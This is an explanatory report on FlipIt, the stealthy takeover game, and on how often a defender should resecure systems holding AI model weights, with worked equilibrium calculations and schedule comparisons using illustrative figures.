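# Stealthy Takeover Games and Periodic Resecuring, Applied to AI Model Weights

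## What a stealthy takeover game is

A stealthy takeover game is a mathematical model of a contest in which two sides can secretly take something from each other. The defender owns the thing, which might be a password, a server or a company's whole network, and the attacker wants it. Either side can seize it at any moment by spending resources, and neither notices when the other does. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2012) introduced the one that gave this type of game its name, and they knew of no earlier work in game theory on such stealthy moves. Defenders who cannot see intruders can use the game to calculate how often to remove any that might be there. AI developers face this question with the machines that hold their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

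### The intrusions behind the game

FlipIt was motivated by a series of cyberattacks between 2009 and 2011. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company detected a targeted attack on its infrastructure in mid-December 2009, originating from China, in which the intruders stole intellectual property. The attack, which became known as Aurora, also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Stuxnet, a computer worm, later disabled an Iranian uranium enrichment facility. In March 2011, intruders breached RSA, which sells security products, and took information about SecurID, the product RSA's customers use as a second proof of identity when their staff log in.

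In an open letter to those customers, RSA classed the attack as an Advanced Persistent Threat. Van Dijk and colleagues use the term for a long, covert campaign by a well-funded, well-staffed attacker against a digital asset critical to its owner. In *Written Testimony* (2011), Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that state-backed attackers try to stay inside a network, so they go quiet, set up backup systems, watch how the defenders respond and adapt. RSA had caught its own attack in progress, but most victims do not. Coviello cited a Verizon study in which 86 percent of the breached organisations learned of the breach from somebody else. He advised assuming that compromise is "probable if not inevitable".

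Three of FlipIt's four authors (Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea) worked at RSA Laboratories. The fourth, the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest, presented the game on 15 August 2011 at Crypto, a major cryptography conference. IACR's *CRYPTO 2011 Program* (2011) lists him as that year's Distinguished Lecturer. In *Illegitimi non carborundum*, mock Latin that he translated as "Don't let the bastards grind you down!", Rivest (2011) compared most cryptography to the Maginot line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that cryptographers make good keys, distribute them properly and then assume that no adversary will steal them. Some earlier research had allowed the adversary to steal part of a key, but in Rivest's view this relaxed the assumption only a little. He wanted models in which the attacker takes everything, perhaps repeatedly, and the victim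 does not notice at once. The full paper appeared online in October 2012 and in the 2013 volume of the *Journal of Cryptology*.

### A button and a light

Van Dijk and colleagues explain the rules with a picture. Each player has a control panel with one button and one light, and cannot see the other player's panel. A player may press the button at any time. Pressing it gives that player control of the resource, unless both players press at the same instant and the presses cancel out. The light flashes if control changes hands and stays dark if the player already had control, in which case the press was wasted. Nothing else on the panel shows who is in control, so a player has to press the button to find out, and every press carries a penalty.

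In his lecture, Rivest called a press that takes control a "flip" and a press that changes nothing a "flop". He remarked that flops are unavoidable. A player who cannot see the state of the game will sometimes spend a press when they already have control.

Players earn one point for each second in control, and in the paper's example they lose one point for each press. The invented round below lasts twenty seconds and uses this scoring. By convention, the defender starts in control, with a press at second 0.

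| Second | Who presses | Light | In control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defender | stays dark | Defender |
| 4 | Attacker | flashes | Attacker |
| 9 | Defender | flashes | Defender |
| 13 | Defender | stays dark | Defender |
| 16 | Attacker | flashes | Attacker |
| 18 | Attacker | stays dark | Attacker |

The defender has control from second 0 to second 4 and again from second 9 to second 16, for a total of 11 seconds. It loses 3 points for pressing three times, so it scores 8. The attacker has control for the other 9 seconds, also presses three times, and scores 6. Together they score 14 points out of a possible 20, because the six presses deducted 6 points. The players divide a fixed amount of time in control, but every press lowers their combined score, so two players who pressed less often could both score higher.

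The defender saw nothing change on the panel between second 4 and second 9. The flash at second 9 showed that the attacker had been in control, but the takeover could have come at any time since second 0. At second 13 the defender spent a point and found that nothing had happened.

A press can stand for a large or small action. At the scale of a whole organisation, van Dijk and colleagues treat the attacker's move as an entire campaign that ends in a thorough breach, and the defender's move as a system-wide clean-up: patching every machine, changing every password, and reinstalling the critical servers. On a smaller scale, the resource might be a single computer. From here on, *intrusion* means the attacker's move, and *reset*, or resecuring, means the defender's move, whether or not there was an intruder to expel.

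### Costs, rates and benefit

The definitions put the scoring of that round into symbols, with 0 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. The *move cost*, k0 or k1, is the price of one move measured in time in control. In the round above both move costs were one second. The *move rate*, α0 or α1, is the number of moves per unit of time, and the *interval*, δ0 or δ1, is the time between moves, or 1 divided by the rate. If γ0 and γ1 are the shares of time that the two sides spend in control, each side's *benefit* is

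β0 = γ0 − k0 × α0

β1 = γ1 − k1 × α1

A player's benefit is the fraction of time they are in control minus the cost of their moves per unit of time. The defender in the round above was in control 0.55 of the time and moved 0.15 times a second, for a benefit of 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. The attacker's benefit was 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

Play in FlipIt proper goes on indefinitely, and the benefit is the value that this average approaches in the long run. (The average may never settle, so van Dijk and colleagues formally take its lower limit.) They also leave out discounting, the usual practice of counting distant gains for less than near ones, so a day of control ten years from now is worth as much as a day of control today.

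An attacker can also choose never to move. They then never have control and incur no move costs, so their benefit is zero. An attacker who makes this choice because every rate of attack would give a negative benefit is *dropping out*, which is the best outcome for the defender.

A strategy in FlipIt is a rule for when to move next. A simple one is the *periodic strategy*, in which a player makes the first move at a random time and then moves at equal intervals. For instance, a defender who resets every thirty days would pick the day of the first reset at random from the first thirty days. The random start matters because an attacker who knew the schedule in advance could break in just after every reset and keep control nearly all the time.

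The attacker might also work the calendar out during play, and so the rules have to specify what a player learns by moving. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish three levels of feedback, which the attacker's press at second 16 can illustrate:

- With no feedback, the attacker learns nothing whatever. Van Dijk and colleagues call such play non-adaptive, since the player could write down the whole list of moves before the game began.
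- With last-move feedback, the attacker learns that the defender last moved at second 13.
- With full-history feedback, the attacker sees every move so far, including the defender's resets at seconds 0, 9 and 13, and can look for a pattern in them.

The panel with the light falls somewhere between none and last-move, because a flash shows who had control but gives no times. In the basic game of Rivest's lecture, each move revealed all previous moves, a rule also described in *Crypto '11 (belated)* (2011), a cryptography blog's report of the talk. In the later journal paper, the default is no feedback. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that with feedback, the players interact in a meaningful way and may even start to cooperate, tit for tat.

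In real contests, one side may get more feedback than the other. Someone who has stolen a password can check whether the owner has changed it by trying to log in, but the owner doesn't learn from changing it whether anyone had the old one. An attacker who learns, at each move, when the defender last moved is called a *last-move attacker*, and a regular schedule is a much weaker defence against this kind of attacker.

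### The same game in dollars

The arithmetic needs some prices. Those that follow are invented for the purpose of illustration, and so is every figure derived from them. Suppose that control of a system is worth 10,000 dollars a day to each side, that a reset costs the defender 20,000 dollars, and that an intrusion costs the attacker 300,000 dollars. FlipIt measures costs in time, so each price has to be divided by the value of a day:

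- k0 = 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 days of control per reset
- k1 = 300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30 days of control per intrusion

A defender who resets every 30 days therefore spends 2/30, or about 0.067, of the value of permanent control, which is about 667 dollars a day. An attacker who breaks in once every 100 days spends 30/100, or 3,000 dollars a day. The attacker's result depends heavily on luck. An intrusion 40 days before the next reset gives the attacker 40 days of control at the cost of 30, a gain of 100,000 dollars, while an intrusion 20 days before the reset loses 100,000 dollars. Neither side can see when the other will act, so each must choose a rate that is profitable on average, and finding the best pair of rates takes some calculation.

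Control can be worth more to one side than to the other, so each player's move cost is their own expense divided by their own gain from a day in control. If a day inside the system were worth only 1,000 dollars to the attacker, the same 300,000-dollar intrusion would give a k1 of 300 days instead of 30. So k1 depends on both how hard the system is to break into and how much the attacker values control. Defenders usually have to guess how much the attacker values it.

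### Weights, and two things an intruder can take

During training, a developer's computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called *model weights*, until the model does its task well. A 2025 California law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The weights are the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

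Stealing weights means copying them onto a machine that the developer does not control. The thief avoids nearly all of the expense of developing the model. According to RAND, running it takes only two more things, computing power and the model's architecture. The computing power is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is the structure that was in place before training began. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of frontier models ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND considered files of that size easier to protect from copying. Even so, it counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models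 from Meta and the French company Mistral.

An intruder in a developer's network can thus gain control of a machine or obtain a copy of a secret. Control lets the intruder read files, run programs and return later, and it lasts until somebody removes it. This report calls such access a *foothold*. A copy is stored on the attacker's own disk, so reinstalling the developer's server doesn't affect it.

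FlipIt does not distinguish a stolen secret from a compromised system. Rivest's slides give the resource a single state, good or bad, and offer "Secret" against "Guessed or Stolen" and "Clean" against "Compromised" as two readings of it. This is reasonable for a password, because setting a new one makes the stolen copy worthless, so a single move by the defender fixes both problems. In RSA's 2011 breach, the two problems needed separate fixes. RSA hardened its systems afterwards, but it could not get back the stolen SecurID information. In June, RSA confirmed that this information had played a part in a failed attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, as SecureIDNews reported in *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011). RSA offered to replace the tokens of the customers most at risk, so that the stolen information would no longer give access to anything.

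Van Dijk and colleagues proposed the game as a model of attackers who want persistent control of a target, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Copying a set of weights can be such a mission, and the game doesn't fit that case.

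## The best resecuring rate when neither side sees the other's moves

The defender's best reset rate and the attacker's best intrusion rate depend on each other. Van Dijk and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a simple version of FlipIt in which both sides play periodic strategies and know the two move costs, but get no feedback during play. In the invented example, where a reset costs the defender 2 days of control and an intrusion costs the attacker 30, the defender resets every 60 days in the solution. All figures below that use those two costs are also illustrations.

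### How long an intruder stays

If the defender resets at least as often as the attacker intrudes, each interval between resets contains at most one intrusion. The defender is in control when the interval begins. Because both sides started at random times, the chance that an interval contains an intrusion is δ0/δ1, the time between resets divided by the time between intrusions. With resets every 60 days and intrusions every 900 days, that is one interval in fifteen.

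An intrusion is equally likely to come at any point in the stretch, so on average it leaves the attacker in control for half of it. The attacker's share of the time is therefore half of δ0/δ1. Written with rates instead of intervals, this is

γ1 = α1/(2 × α0)

For intervals of 60 and 900 days, the share is 1/30. The defender has control for the rest of the time. Subtracting each side's move costs gives the two benefits when α0 is at least as large as α1:

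β0 = 1 − α1/(2 × α0) − k0 × α0

β1 = α1/(2 × α0) − k1 × α1

If the attacker is the faster side, the same argument works with the roles swapped. There is at most one reset between two intrusions, and on average it wins back half of the stretch, so the defender's share is α0/(2 × α1). The benefits are then

β0 = α0/(2 × α1) − k0 × α0

β1 = 1 − α0/(2 × α1) − k1 × α1

When both sides move at the same rate, both pairs of formulas give each side control half the time. *BG-FlipIn*, a 2025 paper that adds insiders to the game, still uses this periodic version and its half-interval argument as its basic model.

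These benefits are averages over all possible starting times, and a single contest can turn out very differently. Since 900 is a multiple of 60, an attacker who breaks in every 900 days always arrives at the same point between two resets. If that point is the day after a reset, the attacker has control for 59 days out of every 900 instead of the average 30. Van Dijk and colleagues show that drawing a new random start at moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on brings the result of any single contest towards the average in the long run.

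### Where the two rates settle

Each side can now work out its best reply to any rate the other might choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of rates that are best replies to each other, so neither side would gain by changing its own rate alone.

While the attacker is the slower side, its benefit is

β1 = α1 × (1/(2 × α0) − k1)

The bracket is the average gain from an intrusion, which is half a reset interval, minus the intrusion's cost. If the bracket is negative, intrusions cost more than they gain on average, so the attacker's best rate is zero. If it is positive, the attacker should speed up until it moves more often than the defender. Some intrusions are then wasted on a system the attacker already controls, and the best rate is √(α0/(2 × k1)). If the bracket is zero, the average gain equals the cost, so every rate from zero up to 1/(2 × k1) gives the attacker zero benefit.

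The defender faces a similar choice. Against a slow attacker, extra resets shorten the intrusions but cost more. The benefit peaks where one more reset would save exactly as much as it costs, which means that α1/(2 × α0²) equals k0. The defender's best rate is therefore

α0 = √(α1/(2 × k0))

Now suppose that resets are cheaper than intrusions, as in the example, and try the possible rates for the defender:

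- Above 1/(2 × k1), the attacker drops out. A defender whom nobody attacks would do better to stop paying for resets, so this can't be an equilibrium.
- Below 1/(2 × k1), the attacker overtakes the defender. The defender's moves are cheap enough that it would gain by speeding up, so this can't be an equilibrium either.
- At exactly 1/(2 × k1), the attacker is indifferent between many rates. Only one of them makes 1/(2 × k1) the defender's best reply, and that pair of rates is the equilibrium.

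Theorem 1 of van Dijk and colleagues gives the rates for every combination of costs, and their proof gives the benefits:

| Move costs | Defender's rate α0 | Attacker's rate α1 | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 < k1 | 1/(2 × k1) | k0/(2 × k1²) | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 |
| k0 = k1 | 1/(2 × k0) | 1/(2 × k0) | 0 | 0 |
| k0 > k1 | k1/(2 × k0²) | 1/(2 × k0) | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

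In the running example, the defender resets every 2 × 30 = 60 days, and the attacker breaks in every 2 × 30² ÷ 2 = 900 days. The attacker is in control 1/30 of the time, and the defender spends another 2/60, or 1/30, of the value of control on resets. The defender's benefit is 1 − 1/30 − 1/30, or about 0.93. Of a possible 10,000 dollars a day, the defender keeps 9,333 and loses 333 to intruders and 333 to resets. Each intrusion gives the attacker an average of 30 days of control, worth 300,000 dollars, which equals the cost of the intrusion.

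The side whose moves cost more ends up with no net gain because its moves only break even on average. Suppose that side is the attacker. If an average intrusion earned a profit, the attacker would break in more often, and the defender, whose resets cost less, would respond by resetting more often. This would shorten each intrusion until the profit was gone. The attacker can still be in control for a good part of the time, but its intrusions cost as much as that control is worth. The same happens to the defender when its moves cost more.

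The closer the two costs are, the more of the resource's value the two sides use up fighting over it. In an example from Van Dijk and colleagues, k0 is 1 and k1 is 1.5. The defender is in control two thirds of the time, but its moves use up half of that gain, leaving a benefit of 1/3. At equal costs, each side is in control half the time, and its moves use up the whole gain.

When the defender's moves are cheaper than the attacker's, the defender's equilibrium rate depends only on the attacker's move cost. If the defender in the example halved the cost of a reset to 10,000 dollars, it would still reset every 60 days, but the attacker would break in every 1,800 days instead of every 900, and the defender's benefit would rise from 0.93 to 0.97. Doubling the cost of an intrusion instead would also raise the benefit to 0.97, and the defender would reset only every 120 days.

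The main practical lesson that van Dijk and colleagues drew from these results was to make resets cheap. They saw great promise in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, because staff can rebuild one from a clean stored image with much less trouble than reinstalling everything on a physical machine. However cheap resets become, doing them too often still isn't worthwhile. At the example's original price, a defender who reset every day would spend 20,000 dollars a day to protect something worth 10,000.

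### Resetting often enough that no attack pays

According to the attacker's formula, the defender can drive the attacker out altogether by resetting at a rate above 1/(2 × k1). The interval between resets is then shorter than 2 × k1, and an average intrusion earns less than it costs. In the example, the defender would have to reset more often than every 60 days. With a reset every 50 days, an intrusion gives the attacker 25 days of control on average but costs the equivalent of 30, for an average loss of 50,000 dollars.

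The attacker can't escape this rule by breaking in at irregular intervals or in bursts. Without feedback, it can't aim for the days just after a reset, so on average each intrusion comes halfway between two resets and gives the attacker at most 25 days of control. A second intrusion before the next reset adds no days of control. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore state the rule for every attacker who plays without feedback, whatever the schedule, and conclude that such an attacker does best to drop out. An attacker who learns when the resets happen can escape the rule, and so can a thief who copies model weights, because the copy keeps its value after the reset.

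Driving the attacker out costs the defender a fraction k0/(2 × k1) of the value of permanent control, or 1/30 in the example. It would cost the full value only if the price of a reset rose to 600,000 dollars, twice the price of an intrusion.

At equilibrium, the attacker is in control 1/30 of the time, although resetting a day or so earlier would keep it out completely. The earlier schedule is not an equilibrium because, with no attacker, every reset finds the system clean and the defender saves 20,000 dollars by skipping one. An attacker who expects the defender to skip resets has a reason to come back. The problem would disappear if the defender could commit to a rate in advance.

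### Announcing the rate in advance

Theorem 5 of van Dijk and colleagues covers a defender who does this. The defender picks a rate and keeps to it. The attacker learns the rate before play begins, though not the dates of the resets, and chooses the intrusion rate that suits it best. The defender can therefore work out in advance how the attacker will respond to any rate it might announce. For the running example, the responses look like this:

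| Defender resets every | Attacker's best reply | Attacker in control | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | drops out | 0% | 0.93 | 0 |
| 59 days | drops out | 0% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 61 days | breaks in about every 60 days | 50% | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 90 days | breaks in about every 73 days | 59% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 180 days | breaks in about every 104 days | 71% | 0.28 | 0.42 |

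The defender's benefit falls by half when the time between resets increases from 59 to 61 days. At 61 days, an attacker can earn a very small gain by breaking in as often as the defender resets, and this takes away half of the defender's time in control.

The best announcement is therefore a rate just above 1/(2 × k1). Strictly, no single rate is best, because any rate above that threshold keeps the attacker out, and a rate slightly closer to it always gives the defender a slightly higher benefit. At exactly 1/(2 × k1), the attacker is indifferent, and the defender's benefit could be anything from 0.47 to 0.97, depending on what the attacker chooses.

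The announced rate is almost the same as the equilibrium rate, one reset every 60 days or slightly less, so the defender spends almost the same amount on resets. Its benefit rises from 0.93 to just under 0.97 entirely because the attacker stays away, which gives the defender the 1/30 of the time that the attacker held the system in equilibrium. However, the defender has to keep resetting, even through years when there is no attacker to remove.

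For defenders with less of a cost advantage, making an announcement matters much more. At equal move costs, it lifts the defender's benefit from zero to just under one half. It can even pay to keep the attacker out when a reset costs more than an intrusion, up to a point. The alternative is to let the attacker play and choose the best rate under attack. If the attacker then replies with its best rate, the defender's benefit is

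β0 = √(α0 × k1/2) − k0 × α0

This is greatest when α0 is k1/(8 × k0²), where it equals k1/(8 × k0). Keeping the attacker out yields almost 1 − k0/(2 × k1). The two amounts are equal when k1 is (4 − √12) × k0, or about 0.54 × k0, and so the theorem has two cases:

- If k1 is less than (4 − √12) × k0, the defender announces a rate of k1/(8 × k0²) and the attacker replies with 1/(4 × k0). Their benefits are k1/(8 × k0) and 1 − k1/(2 × k0).
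- If k1 is at least (4 − √12) × k0, the defender announces a rate just above 1/(2 × k1) and the attacker drops out. The defender's benefit is just under 1 − k0/(2 × k1).

In the example, an intrusion would have to cost less than about 10,700 dollars before the defender did better by letting the attacker play.

Swapping the example's costs shows the effect of such low-cost intrusions. A reset now costs 30 days of control and an intrusion costs 2. Without an announcement, the defender resets every 900 days, the attacker breaks in every 60 days, and the defender's benefit is zero. With an announcement, the defender does best by resetting only every 3,600 days. The attacker then has fewer resets to undo and slows to one intrusion every 120 days. The defender's benefit rises, but only to 1/120.

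These results assume that the defender knows what an intrusion costs the attacker, but in practice it has to guess. Because of the sharp drop in the table, guessing too high hurts the defender much more than guessing too low. Suppose the defender believes that an intrusion costs 30 days of control and resets every 59 days, but the true cost is 20 days. The attacker then finds it worthwhile to break in about every 49 days, and the defender's benefit is 0.38 instead of the 0.97 it expected. If the defender guesses 20 days when the true cost is 30, it resets about every 40 days, keeps the attacker out, and has a benefit of 0.95. A defender that is unsure of the attacker's costs should therefore reset more often than its best guess suggests.

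### Why equal intervals do better than irregular ones

So far, both sides have moved at equal intervals. A defender could be less predictable by using a *renewal strategy*, in which a player draws the gap before each move at random, independently of the earlier gaps and always from the same distribution. In Theorem 4, van Dijk and colleagues prove that a periodic strategy with a random start beats any renewal strategy with the same average rate.

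Irregular schedules have long gaps, and an intrusion is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose, again for illustration, that the defender tosses a coin after every reset and waits either 30 or 90 days before the next. The average gap is 60 days, so the resets cost the same as before. But the 90-day gaps take up three quarters of the time. An intruder who arrives in one of those can expect 45 days of control, and one who arrives in a 30-day gap can expect 15. The average is 37.5 days, compared with 30 under equal intervals. An intrusion that used to break even now makes an average profit of 75,000 dollars. To remove that profit, the defender would have to shorten all its gaps by a fifth.

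Completely random resets are worse still. Under an *exponential strategy*, a reset is equally likely every day, no matter how long ago the last one was. If the average gap is 60 days, an intruder can always expect another 60 days before the next reset. By van Dijk and colleagues' formulas for this case, an attacker who breaks in every 900 days is in control 1/15 of the time, twice as much as with equal intervals. The defender's benefit falls from 0.93 to 0.90.

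The proof turns this idea into a short calculation. Whoever moved last is in control. Let y be the time since the last reset, let a(y) be the probability density of y at a randomly chosen moment, and let S(y) be the chance that the attacker's last move was more than y days ago. The defender's share of the time is then

γ0 = ∫ a(y) × S(y) dy

S(y) can only fall as y grows, since an intrusion is more likely to have happened in the last fifty days than in the last ten. The defender therefore wants y to be small as often as possible, but its move rate limits this. The density a(y) equals α0 times the chance that a gap lasts longer than y, so it never exceeds α0, and it must integrate to 1. The best density therefore stays at α0 from y = 0 to y = 1/α0 and then drops to zero. This happens only if every gap lasts exactly 1/α0, which is the periodic strategy.

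The same calculation sometimes gives a tie between equal and irregular intervals, although van Dijk and colleagues claim that equal intervals are strictly better. If the attacker breaks in every 10 days and resets are always at least 10 days apart, each reset gives the defender 5 days of control on average, whether or not the gaps are equal.

The same argument applies to the attacker, so neither side has a reason to use an irregular renewal schedule. The argument also holds if one or both sides learn the other's rate before play begins, as in Theorem 5.

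### Schedules and attackers outside the proof

A defender could use a schedule that isn't a renewal strategy, such as one that follows every long gap with a short one, or a list of dates with some other pattern. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open whether equal intervals are still best when such schedules are allowed. For technical reasons, their theorem also doesn't cover irregular schedules whose gaps are all multiples of some fixed length. The coin-toss schedule is one of these, but its arithmetic is still correct against an attacker who breaks in at a random moment.

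The proof also assumes that the attacker responds only to the defender's rate when it compares schedules. An attacker who knew the whole distribution of gaps between resets might choose a different intrusion rate for each kind of schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues report that, against such an attacker, exponential resets do better than periodic ones whenever an intrusion costs less than twice as much as a reset. Their own results contradict this over much of that range. At equal costs, Theorem 5 gives the periodic defender a benefit of just under 0.5, while their table lists 0.13 for the best exponential schedule.

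Feedback during play changes the problem more deeply, because an attacker who learns when the last reset took place can easily predict the next one if the intervals are equal. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a game in which the attacker can see everything the defender does, several components are at stake and both sides have strictly limited resources. In that game, periodic defence and intrusions at independent random intervals are still best replies to each other, even when both sides are free to adapt. The rules differ from FlipIt's, so the result doesn't automatically apply there.

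Other changes to the rules could also shift the best rate. Van Dijk and colleagues list several that they did not solve, including a cap on either side's budget, a contest that ends on a fixed date, and moves that cost more the longer the other side has been in control. They also suggest a version in which a move works only some of the time, so a defender could reset the system and still have an intruder in it.

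## The best schedule when the attacker learns when the defender moves

An intruder usually learns more about its victim's schedule than the victim learns about the intruder. A thief can tell when a stolen password has stopped working. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the same is true of a stolen decryption key, which also lets the thief read messages unnoticed. A stolen signing key is riskier to use, because a forged message may alert the owner. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) points out that an intruder may be able to learn from an organisation's logs when staff last rotated the keys or rebuilt a machine. The interval between resets is often no secret either, because many organisations make all staff change passwords every 90 days.

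The last-move attacker represents this kind of intruder. Knowing the dates of earlier resets as well as the last one would not help it further against a defender who resets at equal intervals or draws each gap independently of the previous ones.

### How a regular schedule fails

In the running example (2 days of control per reset and 30 per intrusion, all figures again illustrative), the defender reset every 60 days against an attacker without feedback. Suppose instead that a last-move attacker knows the interval, breaks in, and learns that the last reset was 23 days ago. The next reset must be 37 days away, so the attacker can break in again immediately after it, and after every later reset.

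Each intrusion now lasts 60 days instead of an average of 30. The attacker is in control almost all the time, and its benefit is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. The defender's benefit is −2/60, or about −0.03, so it would do better to stop resetting altogether. For any interval longer than k1, the two benefits are

β0 = −k0/δ0

β1 = 1 − k1/δ0

The defender can still drive this attacker out, but only by resetting so often that even a perfectly timed intrusion costs the attacker more than it gains. This requires a reset rate above 1/k1, which in the example means more than one reset every 30 days, twice the rate that keeps out an attacker without feedback. The extra resets cost about 333 dollars a day, which lowers the defender's benefit from 0.97 to just under 1 − k0/k1, or 0.93.

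This defence can fail completely if the defender slightly overestimates how much control the attacker needs to make an intrusion worthwhile. Suppose the defender resets every 29 days, believing the attacker needs 30 days of control, when 20 are enough. The attacker then breaks in after every reset, and the defender's benefit is −0.07.

### Making the next reset unpredictable

Against a last-move attacker, van Dijk and colleagues propose the exponential strategy, in which the defender resets at completely random times. Knowing the date of the last reset then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Against an attacker without feedback, this strategy did worse than resetting at equal intervals.

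To see why, suppose the attacker learns that the last reset was y days ago. The probability density of waiting another x days for the next one is the density of a gap of x + y days, divided by the chance that a gap lasts longer than y days:

α0 × e^(−α0 × (x + y)) ÷ e^(−α0 × y) = α0 × e^(−α0 × x)

Because y no longer appears, the attacker faces the same odds after every move, and the waiting time that is best once is best every time. The attacker's best reply is therefore to break in at equal intervals or not at all (Theorem 6 of van Dijk and colleagues). Neither option uses the feedback the attacker receives throughout the game.

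The attacker still has to choose its interval δ1. Each intrusion gives it control until the next reset, or until its own next move if that comes first. Let z be α0 × δ1, the average number of resets between two intrusions. The benefits are

β0 = 1 − (1 − e^(−z))/z − k0 × α0

β1 = (1 − e^(−z))/z − k1/δ1

If the attacker leaves a long time between intrusions, each one gives it nearly 1/α0 days of control, the average gap between resets. It can never expect more than that. So the attacker drops out if the average gap is no longer than k1. If the gap is longer, Theorem 7 gives the attacker's best interval as the one that satisfies

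(1 + z) × e^(−z) = 1 − k1 × α0

With resets every 60 days on average, the attacker in the running example breaks in about every 101 days and is in control 48 percent of the time. The defender's benefit is 0.48, compared with −0.03 on the regular 60-day schedule, although the defender spends the same amount on resets in both cases.

The defender can do better still by choosing the rate with the attacker's reply in mind. Theorem 8 gives the best rate, which depends on how the two move costs compare:

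- If k0 is less than 0.854 × k1, the defender should reset at an average rate of 1/k1. The attacker drops out, and the defender's benefit is 1 − k0/k1.
- If k0 is at least 0.854 × k1, keeping the attacker out is too expensive. The defender finds the z for which k0/k1 = (e^z − 1 − z)/z³ and resets at a rate of (1 − (1 + z) × e^(−z))/k1. The attacker keeps playing, with a benefit of e^(−z).

The best reset rate changes abruptly at this threshold. Just below it, the average gap between resets is k1. Just above it, the formula gives a gap about five and a half times as long, because the defender stops trying to keep the attacker out and only uses less frequent resets to regain control some of the time.

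In the running example, the best exponential schedule has an average gap of 30 days and a benefit of 0.93. A periodic schedule with slightly shorter gaps does equally well. In their comparison of schedules, Van Dijk and colleagues put the best periodic benefit against a last-move attacker at zero, but this holds only for periodic schedules too slow to keep the attacker out. Random gaps protect the defender against a wrong estimate of what an intrusion costs the attacker. If the cost is 20 days instead of 30, the exponential schedule still gives a benefit of 0.54.

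### Waiting first, then resetting at random

An exponential schedule wastes money on resets that come only a day or two after the previous one. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore tried a *delayed-exponential* schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset and then adds an exponentially distributed wait. A last-move attacker can exploit the fixed wait, because if it moves during that time, it knows it is safe until the wait ends. Theorem 9 shows that its best reply is then to wait until the fixed wait ends, plus a constant further time, before moving again. If the fixed wait is already over, it waits only the constant time. The theorem doesn't specify the length of that constant time.

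Van Dijk and colleagues searched for the best schedule by simulation. They divided time into whole units, played each game for 100,000 of them and averaged ten runs. A reset cost 5 units at every cost ratio except the lowest, where it cost 10. They tried fixed waits from 0 to 50 units with a range of rates for the random part, and searched for the attacker's best constant wait against each combination. Some of the results follow, with the published rates converted into average gaps.

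| Intrusion cost ÷ reset cost | Exponential: average gap | Exponential: defender's benefit | Delayed: fixed wait + average random wait | Delayed: defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 0.06 | 11 + 143 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.13 | 4 + 22 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 4 + 5.6 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 12 + 5.9 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.75 | 24 + 11 | 0.86 |

In the last three rows, both schedules drive the attacker out, but the delayed one uses fewer resets. The improvement is greatest when an intrusion costs only slightly more than a reset. In the first two rows, the attacker keeps playing and the delay helps only a little.

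The published settings leave almost no margin for error. In the last row, an intrusion costs 20 units. A continuous-time calculation, made here as a check, suggests that an attacker who moves 68 time units after the last reset it knows of would gain about 20.2 units per intrusion. The profit of about 0.2 units would be enough to bring the attacker back.

The same calculation gives safer settings for the running example. For each schedule, it shows how much control a last-move attacker can expect from one intrusion at the best possible moment. The attacker stays away if an intrusion costs more than that control is worth. The table is illustrative and doesn't come from any published source.

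| Gaps between resets | Average gap | Most an intrusion can gain on average | Defender's benefit if an intrusion costs 30 days | Defender's benefit if it costs 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 29 days | 29 days | 29 days | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Exponential | 30 days | 30 days | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 20 days, then 10 at random | 30 days | 17 days | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 35 days, then 15 at random | 50 days | 29 days | 0.96 | 0.19 |

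For the same spending as the exponential schedule, the defender can wait 20 days plus a random period averaging 10 days between moves. This keeps out even an attacker whose intrusions cost the equivalent of only 20 days of control. If the defender is confident that an intrusion costs the equivalent of 30 days, it can save money by stretching the average gap to 50 days, but it loses most of its benefit if that estimate is too high.

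### Whether a better schedule exists

No one has shown that the delayed-exponential schedule is the best one. Van Dijk and colleagues left open which renewal schedule a defender should use against a last-move attacker. *FlipIt and the Cramér-Rao Bound* (Schmidt-Nielsen, 2011), a short talk at the conference where Rivest presented the game, had already listed a broader version of the problem, which also allows schedules whose gaps depend on one another. A brief search of later work turned up no solution, so the question is probably still open. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best strategy for a defender who announces the strategy in advance, but its game has different rules.

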